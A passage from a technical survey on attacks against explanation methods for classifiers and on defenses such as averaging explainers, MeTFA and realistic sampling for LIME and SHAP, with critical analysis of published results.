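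*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that steady gradients make a network robust. It compares two adversarially trained networks by how well their gradients line up from one step of an attack to the next, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, the network trained on smaller perturbations averaged 0.76 and the one trained on larger perturbations averaged 0.20. Yet under the larger perturbations, the second network classified 68 percent of inputs correctly and the first 8 percent. A network can evidently make robust predictions while its gradient turns sharply between nearby inputs, and gradient saliency in such a network could remain easy to manipulate.

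In older experiments on MNIST, Ivankay and colleagues attacked the gradient saliency maps of networks trained from different starting weights. With one way of choosing those weights, adversarial training raised the top-50 overlap from 18 to 40 percent, but with another it lowered the overlap from 27 to 21 percent. Both adversarially trained networks still classified about 94 percent of digits correctly when an attacker targeted their predictions. The attack on the maps took only seven steps, so a stronger one would probably have lowered the overlap further.

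Grad-CAM may be a favorable case for adversarial training, because its map is built from the same late-layer activations that the network uses to make its prediction. If training keeps those activations steady to prevent the class from flipping, the map should stay steady too. Gradient saliency, by contrast, depends on derivatives through every layer back to the pixels. Repeating the re-test with gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients on the same networks would test this explanation. The earlier results for Integrated Gradients on photographs are encouraging, since adversarial training accounted for most of the gain in the tests of both RAR and FAR.

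More adversarial training does not necessarily give better maps. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found a general link between robust predictions and saliency maps that resemble the image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured a similar property by comparing a network's gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of real data. On CIFAR-10, the gradients matched this estimate more closely as robustness increased to an intermediate level, then less closely as it increased further. Neither paper's measure shows that a map is correct, but the second result suggests that training for the greatest possible robustness may produce less meaningful maps.

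*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, a newer paper, widens the comparison by ranking training methods on accuracy, training time and constraints on network design, as well as on the worst change in the map that an attack can find. It also examines whether protection for gradient maps carries over to explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which transformer networks weigh different parts of their input. The Grad-CAM re-test could not address this because it used only a convolutional network.

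## Averaging several explainers or filtering out unstable scores

Retraining a network takes time and often lowers accuracy. A defender can instead leave the network unchanged and combine several attribution maps into one, hoping that an attacker cannot control them all. The maps can come from different explainers run on the same image, or from one explainer run on noisy copies of it. Researchers have published a defense of each kind, and both teams attacked their own method.

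### Averaging maps from different explainers

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, rescale each explainer's map $h_j$ so that its scores add up to one, then take the plain average $\bar h$ of the $J$ maps. Their theoretical argument uses an identity that holds for any fixed map $t$:

$$\|\bar h-t\|^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|h_j-t\|^2-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|h_j-\bar h\|^2$$

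The last term measures how much the explainers disagree. Rieger and Hansen take $t$ to be a hypothetical true explanation, and conclude that the average has a smaller squared error than its members typically do. But $t$ could equally be the attacker's target, so on any altered image the averaged map is also closer to that target than its members typically are. The identity therefore doesn't protect the defender, and the defense works only if it is hard to find one perturbation that moves several maps at once.

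Suppose three explainers all give a four-pixel image the map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the attacker wants (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). If she moves one map to the target, the average moves a third of the way, to (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), and the first pixel still ranks highest. If she moves two maps, the average becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5), and the last pixel ranks highest.

Manipulating one of the three explainers can be enough, however, if the attacker only wants to draw attention to one spot. A VGG-16 input image has about 50,000 pixels. Suppose she makes one explainer put all its relevance on a patch of 500 pixels, while the other two spread theirs evenly across the image. In the averaged map, the patch then has scores about 50 times as high as the rest. Removing relevance from a region is harder, because she has to empty that region in all three maps.

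### The attack on the average

Rieger and Hansen attacked the average itself. Their attacker knows the network's weights, the explainers in the average and their proportions, but cannot alter the network. Rieger and Hansen averaged gradient saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each layer on the way back to the pixels. They left out Integrated Gradients because it takes about thirty times as much computation, and Grad-CAM because they wanted explainers that earlier work had shown to be vulnerable.

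They used Dombrowski's targeted attack, including the softplus replacement during the search, on 100 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. The attack on the average ran for 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues had used the same settings for gradient saliency and guided backpropagation, and a learning rate five times smaller for LRP, so the nominal budget was fair.

The table shows how much closer each map came to the target, so zero would be a perfect defense. It also gives the mean squared change to the image in these attacks. The last column comes from a separate attack meant to remove all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the image.

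| Map under attack | Gain in correlation with target | Gain in top-10% overlap with target | Change to image | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

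The average did better than any single explainer on every measure, but a gain of 0.54 is still large. If the original and target maps are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the attack moves the original toward the target in a straight line, the average moved about 39 percent of the way and the single maps moved 52 to 59 percent. The attacker also removed 86 percent of the relevance from the square. Rieger and Hansen say in their abstract that the network "becomes robust against manipulation", which overstates these results.

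*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019), an earlier version of the work, has the same results for the targeted attack but different ones for the square. For the square, the average kept 31 percent of the relevance, while gradient saliency, the best of the methods averaged, kept 20 percent. This relative advantage is smaller than in the later version.

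The change to the image is harder to interpret. Rieger and Hansen see it as a strength of the defense that the attack on the average altered the image least. But an attacker who fails with small changes might succeed with larger ones. They saw no visible difference in any of the attacked images, including those for guided backpropagation, where the squared change was more than eight times as large as for the average. The attacker could therefore have changed the image more without the change becoming visible, and the search may simply have stalled.

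The attack on the average might have worked better with other settings, for two reasons. It used one learning rate for explainers that had needed different ones. Its loss may also have been poorly balanced, because the squared distance between two averaged maps is never larger than the mean squared distance between their members' maps, and is usually smaller. If the weights in the loss stayed the same, the pull toward the target became weaker relative to the penalty for changing the network's output. Rieger and Hansen report only one learning rate and one number of steps for the average, so a reader cannot tell whether other settings would have worked better.

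The 2019 version also proposed dividing the average by the explainers' disagreement at each pixel, which gives less weight to pixels where they differ. Rieger and Hansen did not test this as a defense because the formula is awkward to optimize. It is still differentiable, so a patient attacker could use its gradients to attack it.

### Whether attacks transfer between explainers

Rieger and Hansen expected averaging to work because attacks on one explainer often fail on another. When they attacked guided backpropagation and then computed the LRP map of the same image, the LRP map had usually moved much less toward the target. Both explainers pass a signal backward through the network, so this result shows that even fairly similar methods can respond differently to the same attack.

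Most of the evidence across more distant families of explainers comes from a different kind of attack, which changes the network's prediction while trying to preserve the original map. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), by Xinyang Zhang and colleagues, tested such attacks on four explainers: gradient saliency; CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM; MASK, which searches for the part of the image that matters most to the prediction; and RTS, a separate network trained to produce maps. An attack designed to preserve the gradient map moved it by an average of only 0.04 per pixel, where 1 is the largest possible difference. It moved the CAM map of the same images by 0.24, about as much as an attack that ignored explanations (0.22). Preserving the CAM map did partly preserve the RTS map, which moved by 0.13, compared with 0.22 under the attack that ignored explanations.

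Perturbations transfer better between similar explainers. Those made for plain saliency damaged SmoothGrad maps about as much as a direct attack did, so averaging the two would probably add little protection. Noppel and Wressnegger also note some transfer within a family of explainers, and when the attacker deliberately aims for it. For text classifiers, *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) found that perturbations transferred to other explainers and other models still disturbed the scores, though less than direct attacks did.

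Low transfer is weak evidence for averaging because it measures attacks that weren't designed to fool the second explainer. Suppose one explainer shows the target when the attacker raises pixel 1, and another shows it when she raises pixel 2. If she attacks only the first explainer, she has no reason to change pixel 2, so the attack doesn't transfer. An attacker who knows about both explainers raises both pixels and succeeds. Xinyang Zhang and colleagues suggested combining explainers as a defense, but warned that an attacker could optimize against all of them.

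Averaging is much less promising against an attacker who controls the model. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) describes backdoored networks that fool three explainers at once. The success rates stayed high, and the networks predicted about as accurately as those built to fool only one. Rieger and Hansen exclude this attacker, and acknowledge that earlier manipulations of a network's weights had generalized to every explainer considered.

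### What happened to ensembles of classifiers

Defenses that combine several networks to protect predictions also encouraged Rieger and Hansen. One defense they cite trains the networks to disagree, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it and twelve others that same year. Warren He and colleagues had already found that combining weak detectors adds little protection.

Newer ensembles have not done much better. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested a classifier that combines ensembling with randomness, and found that both caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques cut its robust accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. Attackers can also make mistakes, as in an earlier version of this re-test, where a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

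*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that the leading attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate ensembles trained to limit how well attacks transfer between their members. It proposed an attack that changes how much weight each member gets. An attack on averaged maps might also benefit from reweighting the maps, since LRP and gradient saliency seem to need different learning rates.

The comparison with classifiers has limits. An attacker who wants a wrong label only has to raise one score above another, whereas Dombrowski's attacker has to rearrange thousands of scores, so fooling several explainers together may really be harder. Averaging is also differentiable and adds no randomness, so it should not mask gradients more than ReLU already does. The modest advantage in Rieger and Hansen's test could well be real, but a better attack would probably shrink it.

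### MeTFA: discarding extreme scores

An average is sensitive to outliers, which is why one captured explainer can do so much damage. The Median Test for Feature Attribution, or MeTFA, from Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, discards outliers before averaging. It does this across noisy copies of one image, using a single explainer. To make what they call a smoothed map, the defender

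1. adds random noise to the image $N$ times, with $N=10$ by default;
2. computes a map for each copy, with any explainer;
3. sorts the $N$ scores of each pixel;
4. finds a 95 percent confidence interval for the pixel's median score;
5. averages only the scores inside the interval.

The interval relies on a random score being equally likely to fall above or below the median. The number of scores below the median therefore behaves like the number of heads in $N$ coin tosses. With ten copies, the chance of at most one head is $11/1024$, or about 1 percent, and the chance of at most two is 5.5 percent. Only the first is below the 2.5 percent allowed on each side. By Gan and colleagues' definition, the defender then averages the second to eighth scores. If a pixel's scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0, the ordinary average is 0.35 and the MeTFA score is 0.21.

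A second version of the test sorts pixels into important, unimportant and undecided. By default, a pixel counts as important only if at least nine of its ten scores exceed a threshold, which an algorithm chooses for each image.

MeTFA's smoothed map differs from a SmoothGrad map only in leaving out the extreme scores, which makes it slightly more stable. Across repeated calculations, MeTFA's gradient maps varied 5 to 6 percent less than SmoothGrad's with ten copies, and 10 to 11 percent less with 70 copies and noisy inputs.

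The statistical guarantee covers random noise around whatever image the defender receives. If an attacker has altered that image so that most noisy copies also produce the map she wants, that map is stable and will correctly pass the test. Filtering therefore helps only against manipulations that noise disrupts.

### The adaptive attack on MeTFA

Gan and colleagues ran both a static and an adaptive attack on 100 ImageNet images. For LRP they used Dombrowski's attack. For CAM and MASK they used Xinyang Zhang's, which changes the prediction and tries to preserve the original map. The adaptive attacker minimizes

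$$\lambda_1\|f_c(x')-f_c(x)\|+\lambda_2\|x'-x\|+\lambda_3\|h(x')-h^t\|+\lambda_4\|h_M(x')-h^t\|$$

where $h$ is the plain map, $h_M$ is the MeTFA map and $h^t$ is the target. The static attack lacks the last term. The table gives the average difference per pixel between each map and the target, so larger numbers are better for the defender.

| Explainer | Plain map, static attack | MeTFA map, static attack | MeTFA map, adaptive attack |
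|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Knowing about MeTFA let the attacker undo 58 percent of the defense's effect for CAM, but less than 10 percent for LRP and MASK. MeTFA still nearly doubled the distance for LRP under the adaptive attack, but for MASK it had added only about 15 percent even before the attacker adapted.

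These figures support the claim by Gan and colleagues that MeTFA weakens the attacks they ran, but they don't show how close the attacker came to success, because the paper doesn't report the distance between the target and the MeTFA map of an unattacked image. If that distance was 0.18 for CAM, the adaptive attack barely moved the map toward the target, but if it was 0.40, the attack removed more than half of the distance. A smoothed map may also be unable to match a sharp target exactly, so some distance could remain even after a perfect attack.

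The adaptive attack could also clearly have been improved. Its loss still includes the plain map, which the defender no longer shows to anyone, so part of the attacker's effort is wasted. Gan and colleagues call her the strongest adaptive attacker because she uses exactly the defender's settings, but she could average over more than the defender's ten noisy copies. Averaging over more random draws made the attack on ME-Net strong. Gan and colleagues report otherwise using the default attack settings from the original papers, and they describe no search for better ones. When an adaptive attack does barely better than a static one, as with LRP and MASK, the defense may be strong or the attack may be poor.

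Gan and colleagues did not attack MeTFA when it was applied to LIME or other perturbation explainers, because the existing attacks need gradients. MeTFA's robustness with those explainers is therefore untested.

### Tests by other teams

No outside team appears to have published an adaptive attack on either defense. The 2026 re-test by Hahnemann and colleagues covered only defenses that retrain the network. Noppel and Wressnegger cite Rieger and Hansen for the claim that ensembles of explainers are more robust, but run no new experiment. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that MeTFA's noisy copies may not resemble the data the model was built for, but does not run an attack on it.

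Related work on averaging gives mixed results. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) found that a combined explanation's robustness was roughly the average of its members' and stayed within their range. This is less favorable than Rieger and Hansen's result, in which the average beat every member, but it concerns tabular data and ordinary variation between similar inputs. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) weights the average to maximize robustness. In its experiments, perturbation explainers were more robust than gradient ones, and mixing the two kinds improved robustness further. This suggests that a defender should combine explainers from different families, whereas all three explainers in Rieger and Hansen's average work backward through the network.

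The claim is now routinely cited. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of fairness in explanations, averages explainers partly because earlier work had supposedly shown that this reduces adversarial vulnerability. It cites a 2020 study by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, which, according to Rieger and Hansen, aimed to make explanations less complex rather than less vulnerable. A proper re-test need not be expensive, since Rieger and Hansen ran all their experiments on one model of graphics card, the Titan X, which was already several years old in 2020.

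## Sampling realistic inputs for LIME and SHAP

Most of the attackers so far altered an image. A company that wants to hide what its model does can change the model itself, because it owns it. LIME and KernelSHAP explain a model using only its outputs on altered inputs, so the company can build a model that detects those inputs and treats them differently from real ones. One group of defenses tries to prevent this by replacing the altered inputs with realistic ones.

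### The scaffolding attack

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to use a biased model $f$ for decisions about bail or credit. A regulator can query the model and run an explainer on it, but cannot look inside. The attacker

1. takes a sample of real records;
2. alters them in the same way as the explainer would;
3. trains a detector, here a random forest of 100 decision trees, to tell the altered records from the real ones;
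4. combines $f$ with a harmless model $\psi$, so that the detector decides which of them answers.

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector takes } x \text{ for a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The detector's task is easy because the explainers ignore how columns depend on each other. For tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each column separately. KernelSHAP overwrites some columns with values from reference records, so a large house can end up with the price of a small one.

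The main test used COMPAS, a dataset named after a risk score that some US courts use. It covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The biased model predicted reoffending for every African American defendant and for nobody else. The harmless model used only a decoy, an invented column unrelated to race.

With LIME, the decoy ranked first for every held-out defendant, and the combined model made the same decisions as the biased one. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42. With SHAP, the attack moved race out of first place for 84 percent of defendants, and the combined model matched the biased one's decisions for only 91 percent. When the harmless model combined two decoys, the attack moved race out of first place for 67 percent. A later paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021),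 again hid race from LIME for every defendant, with one decoy or two.

SHAP is harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between the model's output for this defendant and its average output. The unaltered record goes to the biased model, so if the two models disagree about a defendant, the scores must account for that gap. When the harmless model answers all the other queries, the Shapley formula divides the gap equally among all columns, including race. Two decoys also share the credit that one would get alone, which makes it easier for race to rank above them.

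Slack and colleagues also tried detectors of varying quality, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of queries a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LIME's explanations revealed the model's use of race until the F1 score reached about 0.8, and then the attack worked very well. SHAP's explanations began to miss the use of race at around 0.45 but got worse only gradually as the score rose. Changing LIME's settings or the number of SHAP's reference records made no difference. A defender therefore has to make the queries hard to recognize.

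### Two ways to generate realistic records

*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Capel and colleagues, 2020) replaces LIME's noise with records from a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces records, a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this competition. The paper's method, CTGAN-LIME, uses a version designed for tables. To explain a decision about a person, it gives the generator that person's categorical values as a guide and fits LIME's linear model to the generated records. An optional filter discards records that the discriminator classifies as unrealistic.

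Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, compare three data generators and apply them to LIME and SHAP, calling the results gLIME and gSHAP. The tree-ensemble generator follows a random path down a decision tree, sets a column's value at each branch, and fills in the remaining columns from the real records that end up at the same leaf. The RBF generator models the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and draws records from them. The autoencoder compresses a record and reconstructs it with random variations. It performed poorly, and the researchers suspect they chose its settings badly.

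gLIME queries the model on complete generated records. gSHAP still pastes columns from one record into another, although its reference records are more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is why gSHAP is easier to fool.

### Old attacks and retrained ones

Both teams tested their samplers against the original detector and against one retrained on the new sampler's output. The table shows how often the explainer correctly ranked the sensitive column first. The first figure is for the original detector and the second is for the retrained one. Ordinary LIME and SHAP have one figure, for the attack designed for them. Besides COMPAS, the datasets are German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants and has gender as the sensitive column, and Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 US communities and has the share of white residents as the sensitive column.

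| Explainer | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CTGAN-LIME with filter | 99.9% → 84.3% | 60.8% → 28.8% | 7.0% → 6.2% |
| gLIME, tree ensemble | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92% | 0% → 0% |
| gLIME, RBF | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Ordinary SHAP | 42.6% | 9.9% | 18.0% |
| gSHAP, tree ensemble | 92.9% → 20.2% | 28.0% → 0% | 23.5% → 0% |

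The RBF version of gLIME shows how misleading a static test can be. On two datasets, it detected the old attack every time but never detected the retrained attack. The tree-ensemble version did far better, and CTGAN-LIME kept most of its advantage on COMPAS. Against the retrained attack, gSHAP did worse than ordinary SHAP on all three datasets, although these figures leave out the attack's downsides for the attacker.

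No version did well at ranking the sensitive column first on Communities and Crime, which has 100 columns. Some of these columns are population shares that must add up to one. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators miss such rules while the detector learns them.

Saito and colleagues also counted how often the sensitive column ranked near the top. On Communities and Crime after retraining, CTGAN-LIME put it in the top ten 83 percent of the time with the filter and 11 percent without it, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. On German Credit, CTGAN-LIME without the filter put gender in the top five of nine columns 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for ordinary LIME and 56 percent by chance. Their conclusion that CTGAN-LIME remains more accurate than LIME after retraining therefore holds for first place, but for the longer lists it holds only with the filter.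 They give the attacker full access to the generator but do not specify whether the attacker's detector was trained on filtered records. If it wasn't, the filtered results may be too favorable.

An attack can also be stronger when its detector is retrained on a different sampler from the defender's. On COMPAS, the RBF version of gSHAP ranked race first for 10.4 percent of defendants when the detector had trained on RBF records, but for only 1.9 percent when it had trained on tree-ensemble records. An informed attacker would train a detector on each sampler and keep the one that hides race more often.

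IME, an older method of estimating Shapley values, did surprisingly well without a generator. When the detector was trained on IME's own queries, IME ranked the sensitive column first in 77 percent of cases on COMPAS and 67 percent on German Credit, but only 7.5 percent on Communities and Crime. IME mixes the record being explained with real records drawn at random, whereas SHAP by default uses cluster centers, which may not resemble any real person. Adding the tree ensemble to IME changed its results little.

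SHLIME (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each column's LIME score by its SHAP score, without changing the queries. On COMPAS, it identified race more than 80 percent of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the rate declined gradually. But Chauhan and colleagues reused the separate detectors for LIME and SHAP, and acknowledge that a fair comparison would need one built for SHLIME. Slack and colleagues had already found that a model built to fool LIME does not fool SHAP, so part of SHLIME's apparent strength may come from being tested against attacks that target only one of its two methods. An obvious adaptive attack would train one detector on both LIME and SHAP queries.

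### An attacker who is selective about when to discriminate

In the table above, the combined model used the biased model whenever the detector gave a record at least a 50 percent probability of being real. An attacker can raise this cutoff so that fewer of the explainer's queries reach the biased model, but she then discriminates against fewer people. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested several cutoffs on COMPAS, with both original and retrained detectors. The table below shows the results for gLIME with the tree ensemble, which performed best in the main test, against a detector retrained on the tree ensemble's output. The last column is the share of real cases that the biased model decided, multiplied by the share of those cases in which race did not rank first.

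| Cutoff | Real cases decided by the biased model | Race ranked first in those cases | Biased decisions that escaped notice, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 53.9% | 85.0% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 14.4% | 0% | 14% |

With the cutoff raised from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker can decide 28 percent of cases by race, and LIME never ranks race first. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja conclude that their methods, especially gSHAP and gIME (IME with a generator), remain robust enough against such cautious attackers, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with their figures for gLIME.

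The defense still greatly limits the attacker. Against ordinary LIME, she could let the biased model decide every case without detection, but the tree ensemble cut that share to 28 percent at best. For SHAP, at the best cutoff tested, biased decisions went undetected in 60 percent of cases with ordinary sampling and 29 percent with the tree ensemble. gSHAP looked worse than ordinary SHAP in the first table partly because that table also counts the many cases in which the retrained model was not discriminating.

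Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also argue that a regulator needs only a few correct explanations to become suspicious. This is reasonable, but the same argument favors ordinary SHAP too. At a cutoff of 0.5, ordinary SHAP ranked race first in 25 percent of the biased decisions, so a regulator who checked twenty biased decisions would almost certainly notice. Results also varied considerably between runs. Under nominally the same conditions, ordinary SHAP ranked race first for 43 percent of all defendants in the main test but 22 percent in this one, so small differences in either table mean little.

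### How well any detector can do

There is a mathematical limit on how well a detector can recognize queries. Let $P$ be the distribution of real records and $Q$ that of the explainer's queries. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records:

$$TV=\max_A |Q(A)-P(A)|$$

Suppose a detector flags the records in some set $A$ as queries. If it sees equal numbers of queries and real records, its accuracy is

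$$\tfrac12 Q(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big)\le\frac{1+TV}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.1, no detector can be right more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, however much data and computation the attacker has.

The same limit shows what a cautious attacker has to give up. Let $a$ be the share of queries that reach the biased model by mistake and $b$ the share of real cases that go to the harmless one. Since $Q(A)=1-a$ and $P(A)=b$,

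$$a+b\ge 1-TV$$

If the distance is 0.1 and the attacker wants at most 10 percent of queries to reach the biased model, she must send at least 80 percent of real cases to the harmless one, so she can discriminate in at most 20 percent of her decisions. Raising the cutoff against the tree ensemble involved the same trade-off.

A defender cannot easily measure the distance. If she trains a detector that reaches 55 percent accuracy, the distance is at least about 0.1, but a better detector might show that it is much larger.

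In theory, knockoffs would reduce the distance to zero. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of columns, built so that swapping any of the original columns for their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. If SHAP replaced columns with perfect knockoffs instead of values from other records, each query on its own would have the same distribution as real data. In practice, a defender must estimate the knockoffs from a limited sample, so some distance remains for a detector to exploit.

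The limit also applies only to a detector that judges each record separately, as the detectors in these tests did. An explainer sends many queries, so an attacker can combine weak evidence from all of them. Suppose a detector flags 55 percent of queries and 45 percent of real records, which is the best it can do at a distance of 0.1. If the attacker receives 100 independent records that are either all queries or all real, she can check whether the detector flags more than half of them. This gives the right answer about 84 percent of the time. With 2,000 records, she would be wrong less than once in 100,000 times.

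Even perfect knockoffs would not prevent this, because records that each look real could still form an obviously artificial batch. KernelSHAP's queries about one defendant all keep some of that defendant's values, so a batch might contain hundreds of records with the same unusual age and length of jail stay.

A regulator can limit this attack by controlling how it submits queries, for instance by mixing them with real cases or sending each one to a fresh copy of the model that keeps no memory. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) instead proposes checking the model's answers for signs of scaffolding.

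### Credit for features the model does not use

Realistic sampling can also change what an explanation means. Ordinary SHAP replaces missing columns with values drawn independently of the remaining columns, which gives interventional Shapley values. To get conditional Shapley values, the missing columns are drawn from their distribution given the remaining ones. This keeps the queries realistic, but it also gives credit to columns that the model does not use, as *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) points out.

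Suppose a model outputs 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else. Half the population belongs to the group, and a second column, home district, matches race 90 percent of the time. For a member of the group who lives in the matching district, the output is 1 and the average output across the population is 0.5, so the SHAP scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

- With interventional values, race gets 0.5 and district gets 0.
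- With conditional values, learning only the district already raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. Averaged over both orders of revealing the columns, race gets 0.3 and district 0.2.

The district gets 40 percent of the credit although the model does not use it. If four other columns matched race perfectly, all five would get 0.1 each. A company could therefore make race look less important by adding redundant columns, without building a detector. Conversely, a model that used only the district would appear to use race.

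Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know which columns the model uses should prefer interventional values. Someone worried about indirect discrimination may want to see that a model's output correlates with race even if the model never uses the race column. The first question is the relevant one for a scaffolded model, because it uses race directly.

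The objection applies less to LIME. In the example, a linear model fitted to realistic records would give all the credit to race, because district adds nothing once race is known. The fit becomes unstable only when the columns are almost identical. But realistic sampling may change LIME's results for other reasons. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja compared explanations of unmanipulated models and found that gSHAP differed very little from SHAP, while gLIME differed considerably from LIME.

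Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a compromise called Neighbourhood SHAP. It draws reference records as ordinary SHAP does, but gives more weight to those that resemble the explained record $x$. If $x_S$ are the known columns and $x^i_{\bar S}$ the replacements from reference record $i$, the expected output is

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S,x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}$$

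where $D_i$ is the distance between the replacements and the original values. A very large bandwidth $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. A small one gives most of the weight to queries close to a real record, as long as the real data have no large gaps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues find that this makes explanations more robust to scaffolded models. How much that says about an informed attacker depends on whether her detector trained with the same weights, because she can ignore errors on queries that hardly count.

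The weighting can make discrimination harder for a regulator to detect. If race has the values 0 and 1, and $\sigma=0.5$, a reference person who differs only in race gets $e^{-4}$, or about 2 percent, of the weight of someone identical. In the example above, with race as the only column and half the reference records from each group, the score for race would fall from 0.5 to about 0.02. Race would still rank first in a model that used nothing else, but it could rank much lower in a model that also used income. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which should reveal the problem.

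*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a related method by Qiu and colleagues that measures how similar each altered input is to real data and adds this measure to LIME and two image explainers.

### Attacks that do not need to recognize a query

Realistic sampling protects only against models that treat queries differently from real data. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) introduces an attack on LIME called Makrut. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's probabilities, but users usually act on the classifier's final decision. Makrut exploits this difference to make all of a classifier's explanations uninformative, to hide the features that decide an unfair classifier's predictions, or to produce a chosen explanation when the input contains a trigger.

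A simple example shows how probabilities and decisions can come apart. A classifier with ten classes looks at pictures with two segments, an object and a background. It predicts "dog" exactly when the object is visible, so the background has no influence on the label. But the attacker sets the probability of "dog" as follows:

| Object | Background | Probability of "dog" | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
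| visible | visible | 0.95 | dog |
| visible | gray | 0.12 | dog (each other class has about 0.10) |
| gray | visible | 0.49 | another class, with 0.51 |
| gray | gray | 0.09 | another class |

If LIME gave all four pictures equal weight, it would assign the background a score of 0.615 and the object 0.245. The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is explaining it, so more realistic queries would not necessarily help. A regulator could fit the linear model to the predicted classes instead, which in this example would give the object all the credit. However, an explanation based on predicted classes alone misses any feature that changes the model's confidence without changing the class.

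Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, modify a trained model so that many explainers assign low importance to a sensitive feature it uses, with little change in the model's accuracy. This attack also changes the model itself instead of adding a detector to it.

An attacker can even manipulate SHAP scores without changing the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), the company being audited supplies the reference records that SHAP uses. It samples them from real data, but weights the sampling so that a sensitive feature gets a low score, and runs an auditor's fraud test in advance to estimate how often the manipulation would be detected. A regulator could avoid this by generating her own reference records, but she would need trustworthy data to train the generator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend a legal right of access to the training data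 of sensitive models.

*Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) presents attacks that exploit the averages in the Shapley formula. Reordering values does not change their average, so an attacker can rearrange a model's outputs among people without changing the exact Shapley values. Practical estimators only approximate these values, and their results sometimes reveal the manipulation. Of the two estimators tested, SHAP was better at detecting one kind of shuffling, and linear SHAP was better at detecting another.

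Neither of these last two papers shows that its attack breaks the generator-based samplers. The biased-sampling attack applies only to interventional Shapley values, and the paper leaves conditional ones to future work. The shuffling experiments used standard estimators. The clearest failures of gLIME and gSHAP appear in Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's tests of their own methods.

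## Detecting or repairing a rigged model

Realistic sampling makes it harder for a scaffolded model to recognize an explainer's queries. An auditor can instead leave the queries unchanged and look for signs that the model treats them differently from real cases. If the company has changed the network's weights, she has to look for other signs or try to undo the change.

### Comparing decisions on similar records

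A scaffolded model uses a biased model for real cases and a harmless one for artificial queries, so two nearly identical records can get different decisions if only one is real. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer use this inconsistency to test for scaffolding. Their auditor sees the model's final decisions but not its probabilities, and has real records that the company probably did not use for training.

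Her basic tool is KNN-CAD, short for k-nearest neighbors conditional anomaly detector. To score a record, she

1. obtains the model's decisions for her own real records;
2. finds the 15 real records closest to the one she is scoring;
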